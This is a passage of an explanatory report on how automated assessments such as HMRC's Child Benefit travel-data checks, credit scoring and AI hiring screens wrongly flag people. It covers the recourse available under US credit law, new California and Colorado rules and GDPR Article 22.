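# Recourse for people misjudged by large-scale automated AI assessments

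## How automated assessments misjudge people

An automated assessment is a judgment about a person that software produces from records, such as that a claimant has moved abroad, a borrower will default or a post breaks the rules. Tax offices, banks, employers, schools and online platforms now make more of these judgments than any staff could read. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million moderation decisions that eight platforms reported in the European Union for the second half of 2025. Software handled about 91% of TikTok's decisions from start to finish.

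Some of these judgments are wrong. Recourse, in the ordinary sense, is any way for a person to get a wrong judgment corrected or reversed, or to be compensated for it. Which form of recourse will work depends a good deal on where the judgment went wrong.

### From record to consequence

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the benefit, but some never report the move. In August 2025 HMRC began a large exercise that used travel data to find these parents. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened at each stage.

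Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, before people travel. A model then turned these records into labels. "Model" here can mean a written rule, a formula fitted to past cases, or a language model that reads a file and answers a question about it. The Home Office used a plain matching rule, which compared claimants' details with the travel data and looked for long absences. The threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts against someone, was twelve weeks. An absence of twelve weeks or more produced a flag, meaning an adverse output about a person, in this case "possibly no longer resident". HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry and asked the claimant to prove residence. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

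*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) puts these stages into symbols that help to locate the errors. The institution wants to know whether a person really did the thing (*y* = 1) or not (*y* = 0), but it cannot observe *y*. It can measure features *x*, such as flights, income and past debts. The best possible decision from those features is to flag the person when the true probability that *y* = 1, written *p(x)*, exceeds a threshold *τ*. In practice the institution has only an estimate of the probability, *p̂*, and a recorded version of the features, *x̃*, so it flags the person when *p̂(x̃) > τ*.

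An automated assessment can misjudge someone in three ways. The recorded features may differ from the true ones, and the estimated probability may differ from the true probability. Even if both are accurate, a probability does not establish what a particular person did. Among people who each have a 90% chance of having done something, one in ten did not do it. Choosing the flagging threshold *τ* therefore means choosing how many wrong flags to tolerate, which Freiesleben and colleagues treat as an ethical decision and not a technical one.

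### Five kinds of error

A false positive occurs when an assessment flags someone for something they did not do or a trait they do not have. For a person trying to undo the flag, exactly what went wrong matters more than the symbols used to describe the error.

- Wrong person: face recognition software links an innocent man to a crime, and the police arrest him.
- Wrong record: the travel data show a parent flying out of Northern Ireland and never returning, because she came home through Dublin and across the land border.
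- Wrong reading of a correct record: a bank holds an applicant's true income and debts but uses the wrong formula to compute the ratio between them.
- Wrong standard applied: a system flags a government employee on an overseas posting for living abroad, although the residence rule exempts such postings.
- Wrong inference from correct facts: a health model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegans often lack iron, but this vegan has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much of it.

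The bank and vegan examples are thought experiments from Huang and Grote (2026), *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. The arrest and the border crossing are real cases. CBS News reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In the border crossing case, HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible.

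A document can usually prove the first two kinds false. A passport or a timesheet can show that the police have the wrong man, and a payslip can show that a parent never left. But the proof can be awkward. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so a claimant who booked a flight and stayed at home has to show that they did not travel. Huang and Grote think the best and simplest safeguard against a bad record is to show people what is on file and ask whether it is right.

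A misreading can be proved if it is an arithmetic error, since anyone can redo the sum. If the record is a piece of writing and the dispute is over what the writer meant, it is a matter of interpretation. Disputes about standards divide in much the same way. Anyone can check the rule to see whether it exempts overseas postings, but two careful officials could disagree about whether someone who spends half the year abroad is still "ordinarily resident".

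Wrong inferences are the hardest to disprove because no document can refute a probability. The man with thalassemia can produce his diagnosis, but he must then explain why it breaks the link between diet and fatigue. To do that, he needs to know some medicine and guess what the model relied on. A student flagged by an AI-writing detector is in a similar position, because everyone has an accurate copy of the essay and only the inference is in dispute.

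### How an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags

Suppose an agency uses a model to assess ten million people, of whom 100,000 did what the model is meant to detect. The base rate, the share of assessed people who did it, is 1%. The model correctly flags 95% of those who did it and wrongly flags 1% of those who did not.

Of the ten million people assessed, 100,000 are guilty. The model correctly flags 95,000 of them and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9.9 million innocent people, which is 99,000. So 99,000 of its 194,000 flags (51%) are wrong. The model judges 99% of the ten million people correctly, yet a flagged person is slightly more likely than not to be innocent. An agency that quotes only the 99% figure will mislead people, even though the figure is accurate.

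If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases the model catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the share of flags that are wrong is *f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb]*. For the same model, this share varies widely with the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 91% |
| 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 51% |
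| 10% | 950,000 | 90,000 | 9% |

People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a test result, which psychologists call "base rate neglect". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the textbook case of breast cancer screening, in which 1% of the women have cancer and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

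A stricter threshold reduces false alerts, though less than one would expect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that watches 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The probability of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the rule accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average. An innocent person's chance of being flagged is therefore about 0.0226%, which would produce 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people. If the city also had ten real offenders and the rule caught them all, 96% of its flags would still be wrong.

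High volume also produces many wrong flags, even when most flags are right. TikTok reports that 97.6% of its flags are correct. In half a year of data from the EU database, Trujillo and colleagues found 169 million decisions that TikTok had made on its own initiative under its terms of service. If the reported rate holds for all of them, about four million were wrong.

The Child Benefit exercise provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61% of those claimants ineligible. True cases therefore made up about 1.1% of the whole sample, and roughly 0.7% of everyone else was wrongly flagged, which is close to the imaginary agency's results. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that in the full exercise some 14,400 claimants were eligible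 out of about 23,700 closed cases, so 61% of those flags were wrong, compared with 39% in the pilot.

Both figures are somewhat uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, so those counted as "ineligible" may include some eligible parents who missed a letter. In the full exercise, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not qualify. Still, the errors in these labels would have to be very large for the system's flags to be reliable enough to act on without checking.

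### What checking would cost, and why institutions skip it

If a trained person needs ten minutes to check a case, checking all ten million people in the example would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than a thousand staff for a year, and no agency will do that. Checking only the 194,000 flagged people would take about 32,000 hours, or roughly twenty staff for a year, which is not a great expense for an agency that deals with ten million people. These checks would not find the 5,000 missed cases, but they could clear most of the 99,000 wrongly flagged people before anything happened to them.

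During HMRC's pilot, experienced staff checked each matched claimant's payroll tax records for signs of continuing work in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. Experienced staff were not available in time for the full exercise, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check required too much judgment for them and moved it to the end of the process, after it had suspended payments. Operational and policy staff made this decision at a workshop, and no single senior official was accountable for the exercise.

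Incentives look like a better explanation than a lack of money. HMRC expected the exercise to return £14 for every £1 spent, when the Treasury normally asks for £3, so it could have paid for a slower start. Savings showed up in HMRC's performance figures, while a wrong flag mostly hurt the claimant, who lost the income and had to assemble the proof. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. The pilot's good results also made caution look unnecessary, and HMRC took them as support for suspending payments at once.

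In a Department for Work and Pensions pilot of an algorithm that flags Housing Benefit claims, two in three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that the same algorithm, once deployed, sent hundreds of thousands of innocent people into reviews, wasting about £4.4 million on checks. A pilot's hit rate can fall in wider use if the staff or the sample changes.

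HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check in autumn 2025, within weeks of the first complaints. It told the National Audit Office that it had automatically restored payments to about 40% of eligible claimants by mid-November. HMRC therefore already held the evidence that cleared a large share of the people it had wrongly flagged.

### Human assessors also err

None of this shows that people would do the job better. Human assessors who wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people would also produce 99,000 false positives, and they would need 1.7 million hours to do the work.

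In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 Houston-area magistrates. Given similar cases, a single magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A defendant's result therefore depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

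Human judges also respond to things they are legally required to ignore. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war crimes appeal in which the researchers varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it swayed the judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which followed precedent and disregarded sympathy. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in a second test, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model is the better judge, because law students had behaved much as it did and few people would want law students as judges.

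There is therefore a serious case for automation, which is fast and cheap and treats like cases alike. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes consistently, as Michigan's unemployment fraud system did. The Houston magistrates also had information that a scoring system normally lacks. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings fitted none of the good simple models of that magistrate's behaviour. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of these rulings. Every one was due to an error in the data or forms, a charge from outside the county that was missing from the data, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not hold. Such facts can come out at a hearing, but software that worked from the database alone would never have learned them.

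### Algorithmic recourse and contestation

A person flagged by an automated assessment can try to change the next decision or undo the last one. Computer scientists have mostly worked on the first approach, called algorithmic recourse, which advises people on what they could change to get a different decision next time. For example, it might tell a job applicant that one more internship would have got them an interview. The second approach, contestation, is challenging a past judgment as wrong and asking for it to be reversed.

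Algorithmic recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues put it, assumes the decision is correct and the applicant must change to get a different one, whereas contestation starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong and the person doesn't need to change. Huang and Grote add that algorithmic recourse is cooperative and contestation is adversarial, because an institution may prefer that nobody finds its error. Advice on how to get a better decision in future has to concern things a person can alter, such as savings or qualifications, but a challenge may rest on something they cannot alter, like their race, or on a fact that was true all along.

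Forward-looking advice can be worse than useless to someone a system has misjudged. A parent in Belfast who never moved abroad gains nothing from learning that fewer flights would have kept her benefit payments going. She needs to know which journey the record shows, and she needs someone with the power to restore the payments to look at her evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision outright. They argue that the information a person receives should at least make it possible to produce the evidence needed for a review.

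*Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the term "contestation failure" for any structural barrier to a meaningful challenge. Not knowing the reason for a decision is the barrier that research and regulation have concentrated on. But a person who knows the reason may still have nowhere to appeal, face a standard of proof that nobody could meet, or win before a body that has no power to provide a remedy.

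## Credit decisions: reasons in the notice and disputes over the file

American lenders have scored applicants by formula since the late 1950s, and people refused credit have had legal ways to challenge the result for about half a century. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) lets them see and dispute the records credit bureaus keep on them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) mainly prohibits discrimination, but a 1976 amendment also requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Newer rules on automated decisions in hiring and housing copy much from both laws.

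### What a rejected applicant receives

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account or worsens one borrower's terms must send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either list the main reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender must answer such a request within 30 days. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply cite its "internal standards" or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

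The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be ones the lender actually used, and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets a notice say "length of residence" without explaining whether the residence was too short or why it matters. Someone who asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $6,000 has not legally suffered an adverse action, so ECOA does not entitle them to reasons.

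If the lender used a credit report, FCRA also requires it to disclose the score it used, the factors that hurt the score most (usually up to four) and the name of the bureau that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. Anyone who finds a mistake can file a dispute with the bureau, which has 30 days to reinvestigate, or 45 if the person sends more information in the meantime. The bureau must pass the dispute within five business days to the "furnisher", the bank or debt collector that supplied the entry. After reinvestigating, the bureau must correct or delete anything that is wrong or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.

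The rule on unverifiable entries is generous by the standards of automated assessment. A credit bureau that cannot confirm a debt has to remove it, even if the borrower has no proof either, whereas HMRC left it to the parents it had flagged to prove their case.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. If an applicant's total falls below the lender's pass mark, the lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The commentary on Regulation B accepts both methods.

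| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 100 | 40 | 105 | 45 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 45 | 70 | 25 | 95 | 50 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 50 | 15 | 55 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 25 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 165 | 250 | 85 | 285 | 120 |

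Compared with people who just passed, the applicant loses 40, 25, 15 and 5 points on four factors, and the notice lists them in that order. Each factor has a reason code, a label tied to a stock phrase such as "delinquent credit obligations". Compared with all applicants, she loses the most points on her use of credit limits, so the notice lists that reason first. Either notice would be lawful, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

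The ranking also doesn't show how far short she fell. Suppose the late payments on her file belong to someone else, and correcting the error restores the 40 points. Her score would rise to 205, and the lender would still refuse her. To reach 245, she would have to recover all the points she lost on the first three factors. The notice does not include the points, so she cannot know beforehand whether disproving the main reason will get her the loan.

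### When the factors interact

Subtraction works because the scorecard is a sum. Many machine-learning models are not, since the effect of one factor depends on the others.

Suppose a model estimates a typical applicant's risk of default at 5% and this applicant's at 35%. A missed payment adds 10 percentage points whatever else is in the file. Heavy card use adds 4 by itself and a short credit history adds 2, but the combination adds another 14, because new borrowers with heavy card use often defaulted in the model's training data. Someone has to decide how to divide those 14 points between card use and credit history before the lender can rank the reasons.

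| Factor | Effect when added alone | Fall in risk if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Heavy card use | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 16 | 9 |

Adding each factor alone makes the missed payment the main reason. Removing each factor from the full file puts it last. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, puts it in the middle. For factor *i* out of *n*, the value is

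*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the factors in *S* take the applicant's values. In effect it introduces the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Card use comes before credit history in half of the orders, when it adds 4 points, and after it in the other half, when it adds 18, so its value is 11.

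*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this idea into SHAP, now probably the best-known family of attribution methods. Zest AI, which builds lending models, developed a related method called generalized integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each factor along a path from a reference applicant to the real one. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, instead restricts its neural networks for credit scoring so that each factor can push the risk in only one direction, though factors can still interact. A notice will therefore never list paying on time as a reason against someone.

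The order of the reasons also depends on which reference applicant the lender picks, as with a scorecard, and on how it groups the inputs. A model may have thirty variables that describe card balances, each with a small effect. Each could rank below a single missed payment even though their combined effect ranks well above it. None of these choices is dishonest, but Regulation B requires the "principal" reasons without fixing a way to measure them. A rejected applicant can't tell which method the lender used, and may not find even a true reason useful.

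### The withdrawn circulars and the new Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, once had published answers to some of these questions. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, it took the position that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Circular 2023-03 (2023) warned lenders against ticking whichever box on the regulation's sample form came closest to the real reason. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

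Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The others include a 2022 circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation of a dispute, two older bulletins on furnishers' duties, and a 2021 opinion against matching records to people by name alone, which can put a stranger's debts on someone's file.

Lenders must still give specific principal reasons after the withdrawal, because circulars only interpret the law. The commentary still requires those reasons to be the real ones, and neither the statute nor the regulation contains an exception for models that are hard to explain. But applicants lost a regulator committed to a strict reading. In the notice of withdrawal, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the step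 "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), a legal advocacy group, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, publishing the final rule on 22 April 2026 with effect from 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the rule makes three major changes. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and it nearly ends special credit programmes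 run by for-profit lenders for disadvantaged groups. KPMG (2026) also describes a companion rule on small-business lending data. None of these changes removes the duty to send reasons.

The change on disparate impact still matters to people misjudged by a model, because a disparate impact claim challenges the model's inference and doesn't require a mistake in anyone's file. The claim has to show that a factor works against a group without good reason.

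### How many files are wrong, and what disputes achieve

The strongest measurement of errors in credit files is more than a decade old. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recruited 1,001 people whose credit scores roughly matched the national spread for its *Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003* (2012). A trained helper reviewed each person's reports from the three national bureaus with them. Anyone who found an error that might affect their score filed an official dispute, and the researchers later compared the reports and scores from before and after the dispute.

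Of the 1,001 people, 262 (26%) disputed something. A bureau changed at least one report for 206 of them (about four in five), and 129 saw a score change. For 52 people, about one in five of those who disputed and 5.2% of the whole sample, the score rose enough to put them in a cheaper price band for a car loan. Roughly 200 million Americans have credit files, and 5% of them is ten million people.

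The FTC could not say who was right when a bureau refused to make a change. For a follow-up report published in January 2015, it went back to 121 participants with at least one unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau's information was correct, and 84 still thought some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up the dispute.

Other studies give very different figures, largely because they count different things. *U.S. Consumer Credit Reports: Measuring Accuracy and Dispute Impacts* (Turner, Varghese and Walker, 2011) found that only about 0.5% of the reports examined led to a dispute that moved the person into a better price band. That study counted reports rather than people, and most people have three, so someone with one bad report could also add two good ones to the total. The credit bureaus' trade association also paid for the study. Consumer Reports' *A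 Broken System* (2021) found at least one error in the files of 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers. But people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors were in names and addresses, which don't affect a score. The FTC's 5% is the figure to use for errors that cost people money, though files and bureaus have changed since 2012.

When a consumer disputes an error, the bureau reduces the complaint to a short code, attaches any documents, and sends it to the furnisher, whose staff or software compares it with the furnisher's own records. Disputes often fail because the mistake began in those records, so the comparison confirms it. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report kept showing a growing debt after her card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her account. She disputed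 it without success. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her claim that the three bureaus had failed to reinvestigate properly.

Credit bureaus are less likely to review disputes carefully when they receive so many. When the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million in January 2025 for mishandling disputes, it said the company received about 765,000 a month. It found that Equifax had ignored documents people sent and had let deleted errors return to their files. Three years earlier, the CFPB had reported that the three bureaus gave relief in under 2% of the complaints it forwarded to them in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus had begun to dismiss complaints they suspected credit repair firms of sending, so the drop doesn't measure how accurate the files were. Some of those suspicions were surely correct, since such firms do send disputes in bulk, but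 a genuine complaint that resembled the bulk ones could also go unanswered.

### An accurate file and a wrong inference

A successful dispute changes the file but not the model, and it does not require the lender to reconsider the refusal. The borrower can ask the bureau to send the correction to lenders that received the report in the past six months, but in practice usually has to apply again.

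The dispute process doesn't help someone whose file is accurate. For example, a nurse who repaid loans in Manila for twenty years before moving to the United States two years ago might have an American file that correctly shows two years of credit history. The scoring model treats short histories as risky, which they are on average, and the lender's notice correctly gives "length of credit history" as the main reason. The bureau has no error to correct, even though the prediction about her may be badly wrong. After a dispute fails, FCRA lets a person add a statement of up to 100 words to the file, but standard scoring formulas ignore it.

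Courts have defined inaccuracy fairly narrowly. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a borrower argued that bankruptcy had cancelled a student loan that still appeared on the file. The federal appeals court in New York held that an entry is inaccurate under FCRA only if the error is objectively and readily verifiable. The borrower's claim did not meet that test because it depended on an unsettled legal question. A disputed prediction would be even less likely to meet it.

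Drawing the line here can reasonably be defended. A bureau can check whether a payment was late, but not whether an applicant would have repaid a loan she never got. If everyone could demand an individual exception to the formula, lenders would again rely on the judgment of loan officers, who have a poor record of their own. Even so, the law could require the lender to have a person look at foreign bank statements before confirming a refusal, which neither ECOA nor FCRA does. European courts have gone further in cases about the credit-scoring firms SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet.

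### Extending the credit rules to job applicants

Besides credit, FCRA covers reports that employers use in hiring, and its definition of a consumer report includes information on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy and a summary of their rights, and then send an adverse-action notice. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) discusses these duties for employers that buy AI screening tools. Job applicants can therefore object before the decision is final, which gives them an advantage over borrowers, at least on paper.

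Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik want these rules to cover AI scores. On 20 January 2026 they filed a proposed class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold, a hiring-software company, gathers data on job applicants from sources such as social media and location records, then rates each applicant from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". The complaint also alleges that employers often discard low-ranked applications before a person reads them, and that applicants never see the data or get a chance to correct it.

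The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties, and that it skipped the required steps. They do not have to prove that any score was wrong or biased. FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and the National Law Review points out that this adds up quickly for a company with a database of a billion profiles.

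Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates have chosen to share or that its customers provide. The case moved to federal court in northern California, where the company asked the judge to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it only supplies software, which employers build into their own systems for internal use. Much depends on where the data came from. If Eightfold only ranks the résumés an employer has received, it resembles a spreadsheet, but if it adds data it collected elsewhere, it looks much more like the background-check firms Congress had in mind in 1970.

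The CFPB took roughly that view in a 2024 circular, which the complaint cites as support. But the CFPB had withdrawn that circular too, eight months before the plaintiffs filed. An opinion piece, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), rejects the whole approach, arguing that legislators should settle the matter and that courts should not stretch a decades-old statute to do it. The question was still open on 1 October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described what would follow if the court accepted the plaintiffs' theory.

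A win would give applicants notice and a copy of the report, which is much more than they get now. It would be less help to those whose data are correct. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes that the system labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert". An applicant could prove that a listed job or degree was wrong, but probably no document could refute "introvert". FCRA also lets reporting agencies leave out "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, and a company in Eightfold's position might well invoke that exception.

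### California and Colorado

Two states have written rules specifically for automated decisions, and the duties under both begin on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls that date the start of the compliance era for the technology and notes that the two sets of rules differ greatly in scope.

California's regulations fall under its consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses covered by that law. They concern significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, education, health care and lending, in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, explain on request how the system reached its output about them, and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse it for hiring decisions,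 without offering an appeal, if the system assesses only ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so rejected job applicants are not guaranteed an appeal. The privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal credit and banking laws already regulate, so many loan refusals fall outside these rules. California has separate anti-discrimination rules for AI in hiring, which are already in force according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect*.

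Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and Morrison Foerster (2026) describe it as lighter-touch. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision. This is a lower threshold than California's, so a company cannot avoid the law just by having a manager sign off on the score. CFO Dive reports that if the decision goes against the person, an employer using such a tool has 30 days to describe the tool's part in it.

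The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, lists rights to request the personal data the tool used and to have factually incorrect data corrected, which resemble those in FCRA. People can also request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of an adverse decision, a right the federal credit statutes lack. This matters because a reviewer can consider whether the inference fits the person even when every entry in the file is right.

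How much the right helps people will depend on the attorney general, who enforces the act and has to write the detailed rules. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action. The state published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In a letter for the hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and complained that the state had offered businesses only a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit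 by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the deadline as 1 January.

Colorado lets lenders use federal notices to meet the state's notice duty, but law firms describe the terms differently. According to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, a lender meets the duty by sending the notice ECOA requires and any notice FCRA requires. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) adds that the notice must include the required information about the automated tool. On either reading, the exception covers notices and disclosures, and the right to human review appears to remain. A nurse with an accurate two-year file who is refused by a Colorado lender could therefore ask for a person to consider her twenty years of repayments in Manila.

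## The right to contest automated decisions in European law

Colorado's right to human review begins in 2027, but people in the European Union have had a similar right since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. France had passed a law restricting automated decisions as early as 1978. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions about people by almost any company or public body, though police forces follow separate rules. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds on them and how it reached such a decision. The GDPR calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a "controller".

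### The rule, its exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. This sounds like an option that a person has to take up. The EU's highest court has read it as a ban, which a controller can break even if nobody objects. The ban has three exceptions:

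- Contract: the decision is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person.
- Statute: EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- Consent: the person has explicitly agreed.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets no deadline for answering a challenge and no standard of proof. The reviewer can be one of the controller's own employees, and the decision can stay in force during the review.

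This minimum list does not apply when a statute authorises the decision, because the statute itself must then provide the safeguards. Benefits agencies and tax offices usually work under a statute, so a claimant's protection depends on what the national parliament wrote into it. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

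### How much human involvement is enough

A decision is solely automated if no person has meaningful influence on the outcome. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, a reviewer's influence is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A controller can't avoid the ban by having an employee routinely approve whatever the software produces.

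The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had cut off several drivers for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the software's signals first. A lower court had accepted the argument, but the appeal court found that the review was little more than symbolic.

The law sets no minimum time for a review. A clerk who confirms 600 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends 45 seconds on each, which looks bad but doesn't show how much influence the clerk has. The share of flags that reviewers reverse is better evidence. In the imaginary agency described earlier, 51% of flags were wrong, so a reviewer there who upheld a thousand in a row could not have been exercising much judgment. A flagged person normally has no access to these figures and sees only a letter with an official's name at the bottom.

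Article 22's ban and safeguards both stop applying once a human reviewer has real influence on the decision, even if software did most of the work. Someone whom a manager rejected after glancing at a low score may therefore have no right under the GDPR to learn how the software produced the score.

### Legal and similarly significant effects

The 2018 guidelines list denial of child or housing benefit, cancellation of a contract and refusal of entry to a country as examples of legal effects. An effect is "similarly significant" if it seriously changes a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes or discriminates against them. The GDPR's preamble mentions automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Most targeted advertising would not have a legal or similarly significant effect.

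The stage at which a screening system harms someone therefore matters. HMRC's letter to parents was a nuisance but might not count as a significant effect on its own, whereas stopping the payments would. If an agency flags people automatically but an official examines each case before any payment stops, the agency could reasonably argue that it has made no automated decision.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

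SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant known in the case as OQ, and the bank refused the loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and to delete entries that OQ thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

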